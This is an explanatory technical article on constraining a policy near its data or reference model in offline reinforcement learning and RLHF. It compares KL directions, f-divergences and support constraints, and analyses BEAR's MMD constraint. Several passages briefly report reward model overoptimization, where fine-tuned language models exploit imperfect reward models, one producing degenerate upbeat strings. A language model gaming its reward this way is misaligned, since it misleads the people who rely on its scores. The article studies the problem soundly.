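# Keeping a policy close to its data: density constraints, support constraints and the direction of KL divergence

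## What does it mean to keep a policy close to its data or its starting model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by collecting reward, a number that scores what it did. Training changes the system's *policy*, written π, which gives every possible action a probability in each situation, or *state*. Most methods also train a *value function*, which estimates long-run reward. Its usual form, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In this total, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1.

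In classic reinforcement learning, a system acts, observes the result and adjusts. Two other kinds of training start from existing data or an existing model. One trains a robot or other controller from a fixed log of past actions. The other takes a language model that already writes sensible text and fine-tunes it to score well on a reward. Both usually keep the new policy near an earlier one, but "near" has several mathematical definitions that are not equivalent.

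### A robot that learns from a log

Learning from a fixed log is called offline reinforcement learning. Each step in the log records a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a cooking robot whose old logs show it making one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. From those logs, it could conceivably learn to make a soup with onions and carrots without any new practice.

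The *behavior policy*, π_b, is whatever produced the log. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the distribution of actions in each state of the dataset, so it exists even when several people and programs produced the log. Usually nobody has a formula for it, so a method that needs its probabilities has to estimate them, typically by training a second network to imitate the log.

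The difficulty comes from how the value function learns. For each logged step, training moves Q(s, a) toward a target equal to the reward received plus γ times the estimated value of the action the new policy would take in the next state. The log may contain no example of that action. The network still outputs a value for it, but no recorded outcome corrects that value if it is wrong. Because the policy moves toward actions with high estimated value, it drifts toward the overestimated ones. A robot that could practice would try such an action, and the poor result would correct the estimate. Offline, the error remains and spreads to earlier states through the targets.

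In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a standard algorithm on logs from an expert controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The learned values were large and positive, but the policy's actual returns were negative, and adding more data did not fix the problem. They attributed this to out-of-distribution actions, meaning actions that rarely or never appear in the data for a given state.

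### A language model with a learned reward

For a language model, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action, though one can also treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action. Fine-tuning starts from a *reference model*, π_ref, and keeps the policy close to it. The reward often comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Fine-tuning with such a reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

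Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) give an early example in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They tuned GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful style and to summarize articles. Human labelers picked the best of four candidate texts, and the reward model learned from their picks. In the simplest version, all the candidates came from the starting model, so a policy that moves far from it produces text of a kind that was not in the reward model's training data. In another test, a classifier of product reviews supplied the reward and nothing kept the policy close to the starting model. The policy's output degenerated into strings of upbeat words, including "easily easily easily!"

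A milder and more common outcome is that performance improves at first and then declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labelers with a large "gold" reward model, trained smaller proxy models on its judgments, and optimized language models against the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest, the gold score fitted the formula d(a − b·d), where a and b are fitted constants and d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), and further optimization lowers it.

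### The shared objective

Both settings lead to the same objective. Write q for the earlier policy, which is π_b for the robot and π_ref for the language model. Training then looks for the policy π that maximizes

**expected reward − β · D(π, q)**

where D is a divergence, a number that is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, and β is the penalty coefficient. The robot needs the second term because its value estimates are unreliable for unseen actions, and maximizing them leads the policy straight to the errors. The language model needs it because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and enough optimization will turn up answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

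When β is zero, only the reward matters, and as β grows, the best policy approaches q. The divergence compares the two distributions at each state (or prompt), and training averages the results. In the offline setting, the estimated value Q often replaces the reward. For language models, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes implementations as commonly applying the penalty at each token, as β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, and adding the reward model's score at the end. Over a whole answer, those differences add up to the log of the ratio between the probabilities the two models assign to that answer.

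The two settings really do share the formula. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, train robots that fold laundry and make espresso, and they start from reward minus β times a divergence from a reference policy. When training takes many steps on the same data, they note, that reference is typically the behavior policy. (Their own method gets at the improved policy indirectly, through an extra input that marks whether a logged action did better than expected.)

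Some work instead sets a budget K and maximizes the reward while keeping D below it. Ziegler's team did something in between, adjusting β during training to hit a chosen divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. They advise letting the budget grow with log M. A smaller budget forgoes some of the achievable gain, while a larger one risks over-optimizing the reward model.

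The usual choice of D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL distance to a reference policy. However, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs for reasoning that succeeded without the explicit penalty, one of which used rule-based rewards. It describes the penalty as a hedge that limits the damage from a bad reward but doesn't fix the reward. This is consistent with earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warned that the finding might depend on their settings.

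### Support, and the two directions of KL

The *support* of a distribution is the set of actions or answers to which it gives a probability above zero. Trained networks seldom output an exact zero, so a threshold ε is often more useful. In the version that Kumar and colleagues use, a policy stays within the support of the behavior policy if it gives probability zero to every action to which the behavior policy gives probability ε or less. A *support constraint* requires only this, while a *density constraint* requires the policy's probabilities to stay close to those of the behavior policy.

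KL measures closeness of probabilities, and it comes in two directions:

- **Reverse KL**, KL(π‖q) = Σ π · ln(π/q), averages over the policy's own samples.
- **Forward KL**, KL(q‖π) = Σ q · ln(q/π), averages over samples from the earlier policy.

Suppose a reference model has three possible answers to a prompt and gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. After training, the policy gives them 0.9, 0.1 and 0. For reverse KL, the first answer contributes 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.53. The second contributes 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about −0.14. The third contributes nothing because the policy never produces it. The total is about 0.39 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. By comparison, picking the best of 1,000 samples moves a model about 6 nats from where it began.

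Forward KL is infinite because the reference gives the third answer probability 0.1 and the policy gives it zero, which makes the third term 0.1 · ln(0.1/0). If the policy instead gives the third answer probability 0.001 and the first 0.899, forward KL is about 0.72 nats, and reverse KL barely changes, to 0.38. Reverse KL is infinite when the policy produces an answer to which the reference gives probability zero. This asymmetry is why reverse KL is commonly called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering".

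A support constraint, by contrast, does not penalize the shift from 0.5 to 0.9 in the same example. With ε at 0.2, the reference's support consists of the first two answers, and the policy uses only those, so it satisfies the constraint.

The two directions also need different data. As *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, an unbiased gradient estimate of forward KL requires samples from the reference model. A fixed dataset generated by that model already contains such samples, which is why the paper uses forward KL. Reverse KL is an average over the current policy's outputs, so it suits training that generates new answers as it goes.

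### The wider family

Both directions belong to a larger family, the *f-divergences*:

**D_f(π‖q) = Σ q · f(π/q)**

Here the generator f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Convexity keeps the divergence from going negative, and f(1) = 0 makes it zero when the distributions match. The choice of f determines how heavily each ratio u = π/q counts. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) puts this general form into the language model objective in place of reverse KL, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyzes the family as a whole. The table lists the five most common members. The third column applies each to the three-answer example, and the last two show whether the divergence stays finite when the supports differ.

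| Divergence | Generator f(u), with u = π/q | Value in the example | Policy drops an answer that q gives | Policy gives an answer that q never gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −ln u | infinite | infinite | finite |
| Reverse KL | u ln u | 0.39 | finite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[u ln u − (u + 1) ln((u + 1)/2)] | 0.11 | finite | finite |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 0.645 | finite | infinite |
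| Total variation | ½∣u − 1∣ | 0.40 | finite | finite |

The values in the third column are on different scales, so the Jensen–Shannon value of 0.11 cannot be compared directly with the total variation value. The same β also restrains the policy by a different amount under each divergence. Some closeness measures fall outside the family. For example, BEAR, the algorithm by Kumar and colleagues, uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares samples from the two policies using a similarity function.

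Names and formulas vary from paper to paper, so it is easy to pick up the wrong divergence. From here on, reverse KL means the one averaged over the policy's own samples, as it does for Wang and colleagues. General tables of f-divergences often call that quantity "KL" and use "reverse" for the opposite direction. The generators also vary. Wu and colleagues invert the ratio and average over the policy, so in their paper −ln x generates KL(π‖π_b), which is reverse KL. The same generator gives forward KL in the formula above. Levine and colleagues also average over the policy but keep the ratio as π/π_b, so the function that yields reverse KL is ln u, which is not convex.

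Smaller differences in scaling and notation can also confuse readers. The Jensen–Shannon generator in *Beyond Reverse KL* lacks the factor of one half, which doubles the divergence and halves the β needed for the same effect. In the BEAR paper, β stands for the behavior policy, while Wu et al. write the penalty coefficient as α. The safest way to identify a divergence is by which distribution supplies the samples and which is in the denominator, rather than by its name.

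## How does constraining probabilities differ from constraining support?

A density constraint limits the probabilities a policy can assign even to actions that the log covers well, while a support constraint only keeps the policy away from actions that the log covers poorly. Whether the extra limit protects the policy or needlessly restricts it depends on how errors in Q arise and spread.

### How bootstrapping error builds up

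In Q-learning, the training target for a logged step from state s to state s′ with reward r uses the highest-valued next action:

**target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)**

The maximum is over all actions a′. This step is called the *Bellman backup*, and learning from the network's own estimates in this way is called *bootstrapping*.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the best action in the log at s′ has a true value of 10. Another action, which never appears in the log at s′, has a true value of 2, but the network estimates it at 15. The maximum is then 15, so the target is r + 14.85 when it should be r + 9.9. Training fits Q(s, a) to this wrong target, and a closer fit reproduces the error more exactly. Discounting barely shrinks the error as it spreads to earlier states. An error of 5 at s′ is still about 4.5 ten steps earlier.

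Ordinary noise would partly cancel out, but taking the maximum prevents this because it selects unseen actions that the network overvalues. Undervalued ones do no harm because they aren't selected. Actor-critic methods have the same problem because they train a separate policy to choose actions with high Q-values.

Kumar and colleagues call this *bootstrapping error* and track it with two quantities. The total error ζ_k(s, a) is the distance between Q after k rounds of backups and the true optimal value. The Bellman error δ_k(s, a) is the distance between Q after round k and the target it was supposed to match. They obey

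**ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ · max E[ζ_{k−1}(s′, a′)]**

where the maximum again runs over a′ and the expectation is over next states. Each round adds a fresh error to the discounted worst error from the round before. If the fresh error is never more than δ, the total can grow to δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ when γ is 0.99. Training reduces δ only for the state-action pairs in the log, and nothing holds it down elsewhere.

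The failed HalfCheetah runs fit this account. Performance fell as training went on, as it does with overfitting. However, *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning* (Kumar, 2019), a plain-language companion to the paper, reports that increasing the data from 10,000 samples to 100,000 did not fix the problem, plausibly because a longer log of an expert contains more of the expert's own actions but still almost no others.

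Random data gave the opposite result. When Kumar and colleagues generated the log by acting uniformly at random, an unconstrained algorithm often learned well from it, even though the behavior policy was useless to imitate. Under a uniformly random policy every action is equally likely, so none is out of distribution. The two logs also differ in the states they contain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of actions, but it suggests that coverage mattered more than the quality of the behavior.

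### The set Π_ε and its error bound

If unseen actions cause the damage, the obvious remedy is to keep them out of the maximum. Kumar and colleagues analyze a backup that may choose only among policies in some set Π. (They call it a "distribution-constrained" backup whatever the set is, so their term covers support constraints too.) The set they recommend is

**Π_ε = {π : π(a|s) = 0 whenever π_b(a|s) < ε}**

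This is the support constraint with threshold ε, written as a set of policies. A policy in the set may put all its probability on a single permitted action.

Their Theorem 4.1 bounds how far the result can end up from optimal. Write Δ(Π) for the largest expected Bellman error that a policy in Π can run into, averaged over the states in the log. After many rounds, the average gap to the optimal value is at most

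**γ/(1 − γ)² · C(Π) · Δ(Π) + α(Π)/(1 − γ)**

(The proof in the paper's appendix carries a factor of 2 on the part with C(Π), which the theorem as stated drops. The trade-off is the same either way.)

C(Π), the *concentrability coefficient*, measures how far policies in Π can steer the system away from the states in the log. Let c(k) be the largest factor by which any sequence of policies from Π can make a state more common after k steps than it is in the log. C(Π) is a weighted average of these factors over k. If Π contains only the behavior policy, C(Π) is 1, the smallest possible value. If policies in Π could make some state up to 20 times as common as in the log at every k, C(Π) would be 20. If they can reach a state that is not in the log, C(Π) is infinite.

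The *suboptimality constant* α(Π) is the most value that a single backup of the true optimal values could lose, in any state, because the policy must come from Π instead of from all policies. It is zero when Π contains an optimal policy.

Widening the set therefore has opposite effects on the two parts of the bound. More policies can reach more unfamiliar states and try more unfamiliar actions, so C(Π) and Δ(Π) grow. A wider set is also more likely to contain a good policy, so α(Π) shrinks. The paper illustrates this with a small gridworld where the task is to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the behavior policy heads for the bottom-right with a little random exploration. Unrestricted backups spread large errors from rarely visited regions into well-covered ones. Backups that follow the behavior policy exactly keep those errors down but give the value of going to the wrong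 corner. An intermediate set confines the errors with little loss in policy quality.

For Π_ε, Theorem 4.2 shows that the concentrability coefficient stays finite:

**C(Π_ε) ≤ C(π_b) · [1 + γ(1 − ε) / ((1 − γ) · f(ε))]**

Here f(ε) is the frequency in the log of the rarest state that a policy in Π_ε can reach. A policy in Π_ε takes only actions that π_b takes with probability at least ε, so the two policies have at least ε of their probability in common, and their total variation distance is at most 1 − ε. In the proof, this overlap limits how much their state distributions can differ, and dividing by f(ε) turns the limit into a ratio. Raising ε excludes rare actions and the rare states they lead to, which increases f(ε) and lowers the bound, but also increases α.

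The bound is loose. With γ at 0.99, ε at 0.1 and a rarest state that makes up 1% of the log, the bracket is about 8,900. The bound is useful for showing that the coefficient is finite and which way it moves. The overlap step also depends on discrete actions. When actions are continuous, as in the robot simulations on which Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR, a policy that always picks one exact action shares no probability mass with a smooth behavior policy, so the step fails.

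### What the bound assumes inside the support

Δ(Π) depends on the worst policy in the set, so one badly estimated action inside the support can make it large. The case for Π_ε therefore depends on Q being reasonably accurate on every action above the threshold, common or rare. Kumar and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a large neural network can fit all of its training points closely, so its error should depend mainly on whether an action appears in the data and less on how often. Alternatively, they suggest weighting each logged example by 1/π_b, so that rare actions count as much as common ones during training. They tried this weighting with BEAR and found little benefit, so the algorithm uses the unweighted loss.

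The assumption then rests on the argument about large networks, which is open to doubt. If a state appears 1,000 times in a log and ε is 0.01, one action can count as supported with about ten examples while another has several hundred. When rewards are noisy, ten examples give a poor estimate however flexible the network is, and the maximum over many such estimates tends to be too high. If error rises as the number of examples falls, a density constraint offers some protection that the theorem doesn't account for, because it penalizes actions more the rarer they are.

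### What a cap on divergence costs

As an example, a single decision has ten possible actions, and the behavior policy picks each with probability 0.1. One action gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, so the average reward in the log is 0.1. Every action has plenty of data, so there are no out-of-distribution actions to guard against.

A support constraint with ε at 0.1 or lower lets the policy take the paying action every time, for a reward of 1. (The threshold has to suit the number of actions. At 0.11 no action qualifies and Π_ε is empty.)

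Now cap reverse KL at 0.5 nats instead. Let p be the probability of the paying action, which is also the expected reward. The cheapest way to use the remaining 1 − p is to spread it evenly over the other nine, and the divergence is then

**p · ln(10p) + (1 − p) · ln(10(1 − p)/9)**

This reaches 0.5 when p is about 0.5, so the policy has to waste half its choices on actions that everyone can see are worthless. A forward KL cap of 0.5 gives

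**0.1 · ln(0.1/p) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/(1 − p)) = 0.5**

and p is about 0.57. To allow the full reward, the reverse KL cap would have to rise to ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. No finite forward KL cap allows it, since the policy would have to drop the nine useless actions.

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this cost. Suppose that in every state reverse KL is at most 2ε, or forward KL is at most 2ε, or total variation is at most √ε. (This ε is a budget for divergence and has nothing to do with the threshold in Π_ε.) Then the policy's return η obeys

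**η(π) ≤ η(π_b) + 2R_max · √ε / (1 − γ)²**

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The proof writes the difference in return as a sum over states of the difference between the two policies' action probabilities, weighted by Q. Since Q cannot exceed R_max/(1 − γ), total variation limits the whole sum. Pinsker's inequality, which holds for KL in either direction, then says that total variation is at most √(KL/2), and a KL of 2ε becomes √ε.

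So under a tight density constraint, the best performance a policy can reach depends on how good the behavior policy is overall. Even if one run in a hundred in the log is perfect, the policy cannot do much better than the average of all hundred.

Like BEAR's bound, this one indicates the direction of the effect better than its size. In the ten-action example, it allows a reward of 1.1, more than the maximum. (A sharper argument for rewards between 0 and 1 gives 0.6, close to the true figures of 0.5 and 0.57.) It is even weaker for long tasks. With γ at 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no policy can earn more than 100, and the bound falls below 100 only when the KL cap is under about 0.00005 nats.

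The proof also bounds the difference in the other direction, so a policy close to π_b cannot do much worse than π_b. A support constraint gives no such lower bound. Suppose Q wrongly ranks one of the nine worthless actions first. The support-constrained policy then takes that action every time and earns 0, while the policy under the reverse KL cap still takes the rewarded action about 6% of the time and earns about 0.06. The benefit is small here, but it could matter a great deal if the behavior policy was already good.

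### When many decisions follow each other

The loss compounds over a sequence of decisions. Kumar gives an example called *lineworld*, a row of states with a start S and a goal G, where the only actions are left and right. At the states between S and G, the behavior policy takes the wrong action with probability 0.9, but both actions are well represented.

The arithmetic is the same as in the ten-action example, except that there is one wrong action with probability 0.9 instead of nine with probability 0.1 each. A reverse KL cap of 0.5 nats lets the policy choose correctly about half the time, so the probability of ten correct moves in a row is about 0.0009. In Kumar's analysis, a policy that must match the behavior policy's distribution has very little chance of reaching the goal, and that chance tends to zero as the line gets longer. A support constraint recovers the optimal policy.

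Kumar argues that loosening the density constraint is not enough, because a single setting applies to every state and the states need different ones. Between S and G, the penalty should be weak because both actions are safe to evaluate and the behavior policy takes the wrong one more often. To the left of S, the penalty should be strong because one of the actions is missing from the log. If the penalty is weak everywhere, backups at those states can use the missing action. The resulting error then propagates back to S, where it can make moving away from the goal look attractive.

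For reverse KL, this argument depends on π_b being known only imperfectly. If an action were known to have probability exactly zero under π_b, even a tiny positive β would make the penalty for taking it infinite. But the imitation network that usually stands in for π_b gives a little probability to actions that never occurred, so a small β penalizes them only modestly.

More recent work also finds that density constraints can limit a policy's performance. *DexDICE* (2026) studies imitation learning from one set of safe demonstrations and another of high-performing ones. In small problems solved exactly, with results averaged over 50 random seeds, constraining the policy toward the distribution of the safe demonstrations made it inherit their poor performance, even when the high-performing set was very good. Constraining it to the support of the safe demonstrations avoided this. Because the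 exact solutions leave out estimation error, the experiment measures how much a density constraint hurts performance but not whether it might protect against that error. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when robots train in simulation, a policy tied to its starting distribution keeps that distribution's slow and clumsy behavior.

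### Which divergences keep a policy inside the support

Only some divergences guarantee, when small, that the policy stays where the data is. A density constraint that uses one of these might still be a convenient way to get a support constraint. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) writes the strictest form of the support constraint as π_b(a|s) = 0 implies π(a|s) = 0.

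A finite reverse KL is sufficient for the strict support constraint, since reverse KL is infinite for any policy that leaves the support. *ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) shows that this condition is also stricter than necessary. Two normal distributions with variance 1 and means μ apart have the same support, the whole number line, but their KL divergence is μ²/2, which can be arbitrarily large.

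The same pair of distributions shows why the strict definition is too weak to be useful alone. With means ten standard deviations apart, the policy takes actions that the behavior policy would essentially never produce, yet it still counts as inside the support. Π_ε has a threshold for this reason, and a reverse KL cap does not enforce one. If π_b chooses an action once in 1,000 times, Π_ε with ε at 0.01 forbids it, but a reverse KL cap of 0.5 nats lets the policy choose it about 13% of the time. A cap of 2.3 nats, which would allow full reward in the ten-action example, lets the policy choose it about 43% of the time. A KL cap can therefore be too strict about common actions while being too lenient about rare ones.

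**Forward KL** gives the opposite guarantee. A finite cap forces the policy to give some probability to everything that π_b does, but also lets it do things that π_b never does. Suppose there is an eleventh action that never appears in the log. A policy that gives it probability m and shrinks the other ten in proportion has a forward KL of −ln(1 − m). With a cap of 0.5 nats, m can be as high as 0.39, so if the network overvalues that action, the policy can take it about 39% of the time.

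A **total variation** constraint limits how much probability moves in total, so a policy can drop actions or add new ones within that limit. The table compares the constraints. It uses a total variation cap of 0.5, which is the bound Pinsker's inequality gives for a KL divergence of 0.5 nats.

| Constraint | Best reward in the ten-action example | Most probability on an action that π_b takes once in 1,000 times | Most probability on an action that π_b never takes |
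|---|---|---|---|
| Support, ε = 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse KL ≤ 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Forward KL ≤ 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Total variation ≤ 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

**Wasserstein distance** measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Unlike KL, it therefore depends on how similar actions are to each other. Zhang and colleagues prove that no positive cap on it enforces a support constraint, unless the support already includes every action. Their proof takes a small ball of actions just inside the edge of the support and moves its probability to an equal ball just outside. If the ball holds a share δ of the probability and moves a distance d, the Wasserstein-2 distance is at most d√δ. For example, moving 1% of the probability by 0.1 gives a distance of at most 0.01. The move also leaves the original ball empty, although π_b had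 some probability there, so a Wasserstein cap does not force coverage either.

A policy under a Wasserstein constraint can still leave the support, because it moves toward high estimated values and those can lie in the direction of the edge. Zhang and colleagues built a toy problem with two-dimensional actions in which Q rises toward two opposite corners. A policy trained with a Wasserstein penalty followed the rising values out of the support. A step just over the edge may be harmless if Q changes slowly there, and a tight Wasserstein cap stops the policy from moving much of its probability far away.

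## Does BEAR's kernel distance enforce a support constraint?

With a small set of discrete actions, a support constraint is easy to write down. Levine and colleagues suggest penalizing the total probability the policy assigns to out-of-distribution actions. With continuous actions, the density of π_b is unknown, so Kumar and colleagues needed a substitute they could compute from samples. BEAR therefore limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead of enforcing the constraint Π_ε that their theory analyzes.

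### The algorithm

BEAR trains a policy alongside an ensemble of Q-networks (four in the implementation, according to Wu and colleagues). For each batch of logged steps, it does the following:

1. It samples p actions at the next state s′ from a slowly updated copy of the policy. For each action it mixes the lowest and highest estimates in the ensemble, with weight λ on the lowest. The largest of the p results is the next-state value in the training target for every Q-network.
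2. At each logged state s, it samples a few actions from the policy and a few that represent the data, and computes the MMD between the two sets.
3. It adjusts the policy to raise the lowest Q-estimate of its actions, while keeping the average MMD at or below 0.05.

Dual gradient descent handles the limit in the third step. The policy maximizes

**expected lowest Q − β · (average MMD − 0.05)**

and β rises while the MMD is above 0.05 and falls while it is below. This β is the usual penalty coefficient, except that the algorithm tunes it during training. Kumar and colleagues keep its logarithm between −5 and 10, so it can range from about 0.007 to 22,000. The limit applies to an average over states, so a large MMD in one state can offset a small one in another, whereas Π_ε binds in every state.

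When the trained policy runs, BEAR again samples p actions and takes the one with the highest Q-value, which worked better than taking a single sample. Kumar and colleagues connect this to their theory by treating each sampled action as a policy that always takes that action. If all the sampled actions lie inside the support, the backup stays within Π_ε and the error bound applies. The MMD limit is what is supposed to keep them there. (In practice the limit may not even hold: Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020), in *PLAS*, cite the BRAC experiments as showing that BEAR almost never satisfied it.)

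### What MMD measures

Take n actions x from the data and m actions y from the policy. The sampled MMD is

**MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(x_i, x_i′) − (2/nm) Σ k(x_i, y_j) + (1/m²) Σ k(y_j, y_j′)**

The kernel k measures how similar two actions are. For the kernels BEAR uses, its value is 1 for identical actions and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The first term is the average similarity within the data sample, and the third is the same average for the policy sample. The middle term subtracts twice the average similarity between the two samples. If both samples are large and come from the same distribution, actions are as similar across the samples as within them, so the terms cancel.

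The terms cancel only when the distributions match, however. BEAR's formula allows any *universal* kernel, roughly one whose weighted sums can approximate any continuous function. *Copula-based Kernel Dependency Measures* (2012) lists the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels as examples. With either of these, exact MMD is zero if and only if the two distributions are equal, as *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) explains. A policy that stays inside the support but always takes the best action therefore has a positive MMD, so a limit on exact MMD is a density constraint.

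### The argument from few samples

Kumar and colleagues accept that exact MMD matches whole distributions, but BEAR computes MMD from only about four or five actions per state. They argue that this is too few to reveal the shape of a distribution, and that minimizing the sampled MMD therefore matches the supports while constraining the probabilities only loosely.

They tested this in a simulation by drawing n values from a one-dimensional Gaussian and measuring the MMD between that sample and two others: n more values from the same Gaussian, and n values from a uniform distribution over a range around the Gaussian's mean. For n between about 1 and 10 and a well-chosen range, the MMD to the uniform sample was slightly lower than the MMD to the second Gaussian sample. Widening the range raised the MMD to the uniform sample. They concluded that training on the sampled MMD would push a policy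 toward a uniform distribution over the support.

The result is real, but a bias in BEAR's formula explains it more simply. The formula also compares each sample with itself, which always gives a similarity of 1. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) points out that these comparisons bias the estimate and that leaving them out removes the bias. On average, they add (1 − S)/n for each set of n samples, where S is the expected similarity of two independent draws from that set's distribution. Spread-out distributions have a lower S, so the bias is larger for them.

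Suppose the data follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the kernel is a Gaussian of width 20 (one of BEAR's settings), and each set has four samples. The expected MMD² for various policies is then:

| Policy | Expected sampled MMD² |
|---|---|
| Same Gaussian as the data | 0.0012 |
| Uniform within 1 standard deviation of the mean | 0.0008 |
| Uniform within 3 standard deviations of the mean | 0.0025 |
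| Always the mean action | 0.0006 |

The uniform distribution beats the Gaussian only if it extends less than about 1.7 standard deviations on each side of the mean, because only then is its variance smaller. A uniform distribution over nearly the whole support does worse than the Gaussian, and the best policy in the table always takes the mean action. So with this kernel, small samples favor narrow policies over uniform ones. The simulation could not show this because it compared the Gaussian only with uniform distributions. Its data also had only one peak, so it could not test the effect of a gap in the middle.

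Kumar and colleagues add a theoretical example, which extends one from the statistics literature. In it, m² points are drawn from a distribution P, and Q picks among those points at random. For m = 4, Q has 16 points, and four draws from it are all different about 67% of the time. When they are, no test could distinguish them from four draws from P. But Q has more points where P is denser, so it approximates P's probabilities as well as its support. The example therefore doesn't cover the case that matters, a policy that shares P's support but has very different probabilities.

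BEAR's ablation offers a little support. On two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d, four samples gave better returns than ten. The difference was not large, and the bias could explain it. Going from ten samples to four multiplies the added term by 2.5, which favors narrow policies more strongly.

### A wide kernel mostly compares means

Suppose the behavior policy takes action −1 half the time and +1 the other half, and never anything between. Use the Gaussian kernel

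**k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / (2σ²))**

with σ = 20. Two identical actions have similarity 1, actions one unit apart have about 0.99875, and actions two units apart have about 0.99501. The average similarity within the data is therefore about 0.99751.

A policy that always takes action 0 is entirely outside the support. Its exact MMD² is

**0.99750624 − 2 · 0.99875078 + 1 ≈ 0.000005**

A policy that always takes +1 is entirely inside the support. Half of the data are identical to its action and half are two units away, so its exact MMD² is

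**0.99750624 − 2 · 0.99750624 + 1 ≈ 0.0025**

The policy inside the support pays about 500 times as much as the one outside it.

The reason is that over distances much shorter than σ, the Gaussian kernel is close to 1 − (x − y)²/(2σ²). Put this into the three terms of MMD² and the ones cancel, leaving only average squared distances. Two independent draws from the data differ by 2V_b on average, where V_b is the variance of the data, and two draws from the policy differ by 2V_π. A draw from each differs by V_b + V_π plus the squared difference between the means. The variances cancel too, so

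**MMD² ≈ (mean of π − mean of π_b)² / σ²**

For the policy at +1, this gives 1/400, or 0.0025. The policy at 0 has the same mean as the data, so its leading term is zero. Its 0.000005 comes from a much smaller term for the difference in variance, 3(V_π − V_b)²/(4σ⁴).

BEAR limits MMD to 0.05, so MMD² may reach 0.0025. With this kernel, the constraint is in effect a limit of about one unit (0.05 × 20) on how far the average action can move. Both policies satisfy it, though the one at +1 only barely does.

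Using small samples does not fix the constraint here. With four samples from each distribution, the bias adds about 0.0006 to the penalty for both policies. A policy that copied the data perfectly would have a penalty of 0.0012, twice that of the policy at 0.

The example also contradicts a claim in BEAR's appendix that a policy with probability δ outside the support must have an MMD of at least δ times a factor that depends on the kernel. Here δ is 1 and the factor is close to 1, so the claimed bound is close to 1, but the exact MMD is about 0.002.

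The appendix gives 20 as a value of σ in one place and as a variance in another, so the kernel is ambiguous. It also reports that a Laplacian kernel worked well in every case, but the printed formula uses a squared distance, which would make it another Gaussian. The table gives the exact MMD² between the two policies under several readings of the appendix, and for a very narrow kernel.

| Kernel | Policy at 0, outside the support | Policy at +1, inside the support | Which policies meet BEAR's limit? |
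|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 20 | 0.000005 | 0.0025 | both |
| Gaussian, σ² = 20 | 0.0018 | 0.048 | only the one outside |
| Laplacian, exp(−∣x − y∣/20) | 0.0500 | 0.0476 | neither |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | neither |

The wide Laplacian kernel depends on plain distances instead of squared ones. Every action between −1 and +1 has the same average distance from the data, so they all receive about the same penalty, whether or not they occur in the log.

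A narrow kernel does rank the two policies correctly. For a Gaussian kernel, σ must be below about 0.9, but the distance for the policy at +1 is then at least 0.45, far above BEAR's limit. A looser limit would allow that policy, but the distance would still depend on how common the action is in the data. If 10% of the actions in the data are −1 and 90% are +1, the narrowest kernel in the table gives a distance of 0.02 for a policy at +1, 1.62 for a policy at −1 and 1.82 for a policy at 0. The policy that takes the rare action is therefore almost as far from the data as the one that takes an action the data never contain.

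### What BEAR actually compares

When states are continuous, a dataset seldom contains several actions from exactly the same state, so BEAR fits a model to the data and samples actions from the model. According to the appendix, the model draws a number from a single Gaussian, whose mean and spread depend on the state, and passes it through tanh to get an action between −1 and 1.

A single Gaussian can't represent two peaks. If the numbers before tanh are −1 and +1 equally often, the best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density is highest at 0, where there is no data, so even a perfect support constraint relative to this model would let the policy act there. BEAR's experiments would not have exposed the problem, because each log came from a single policy, not a mixture.

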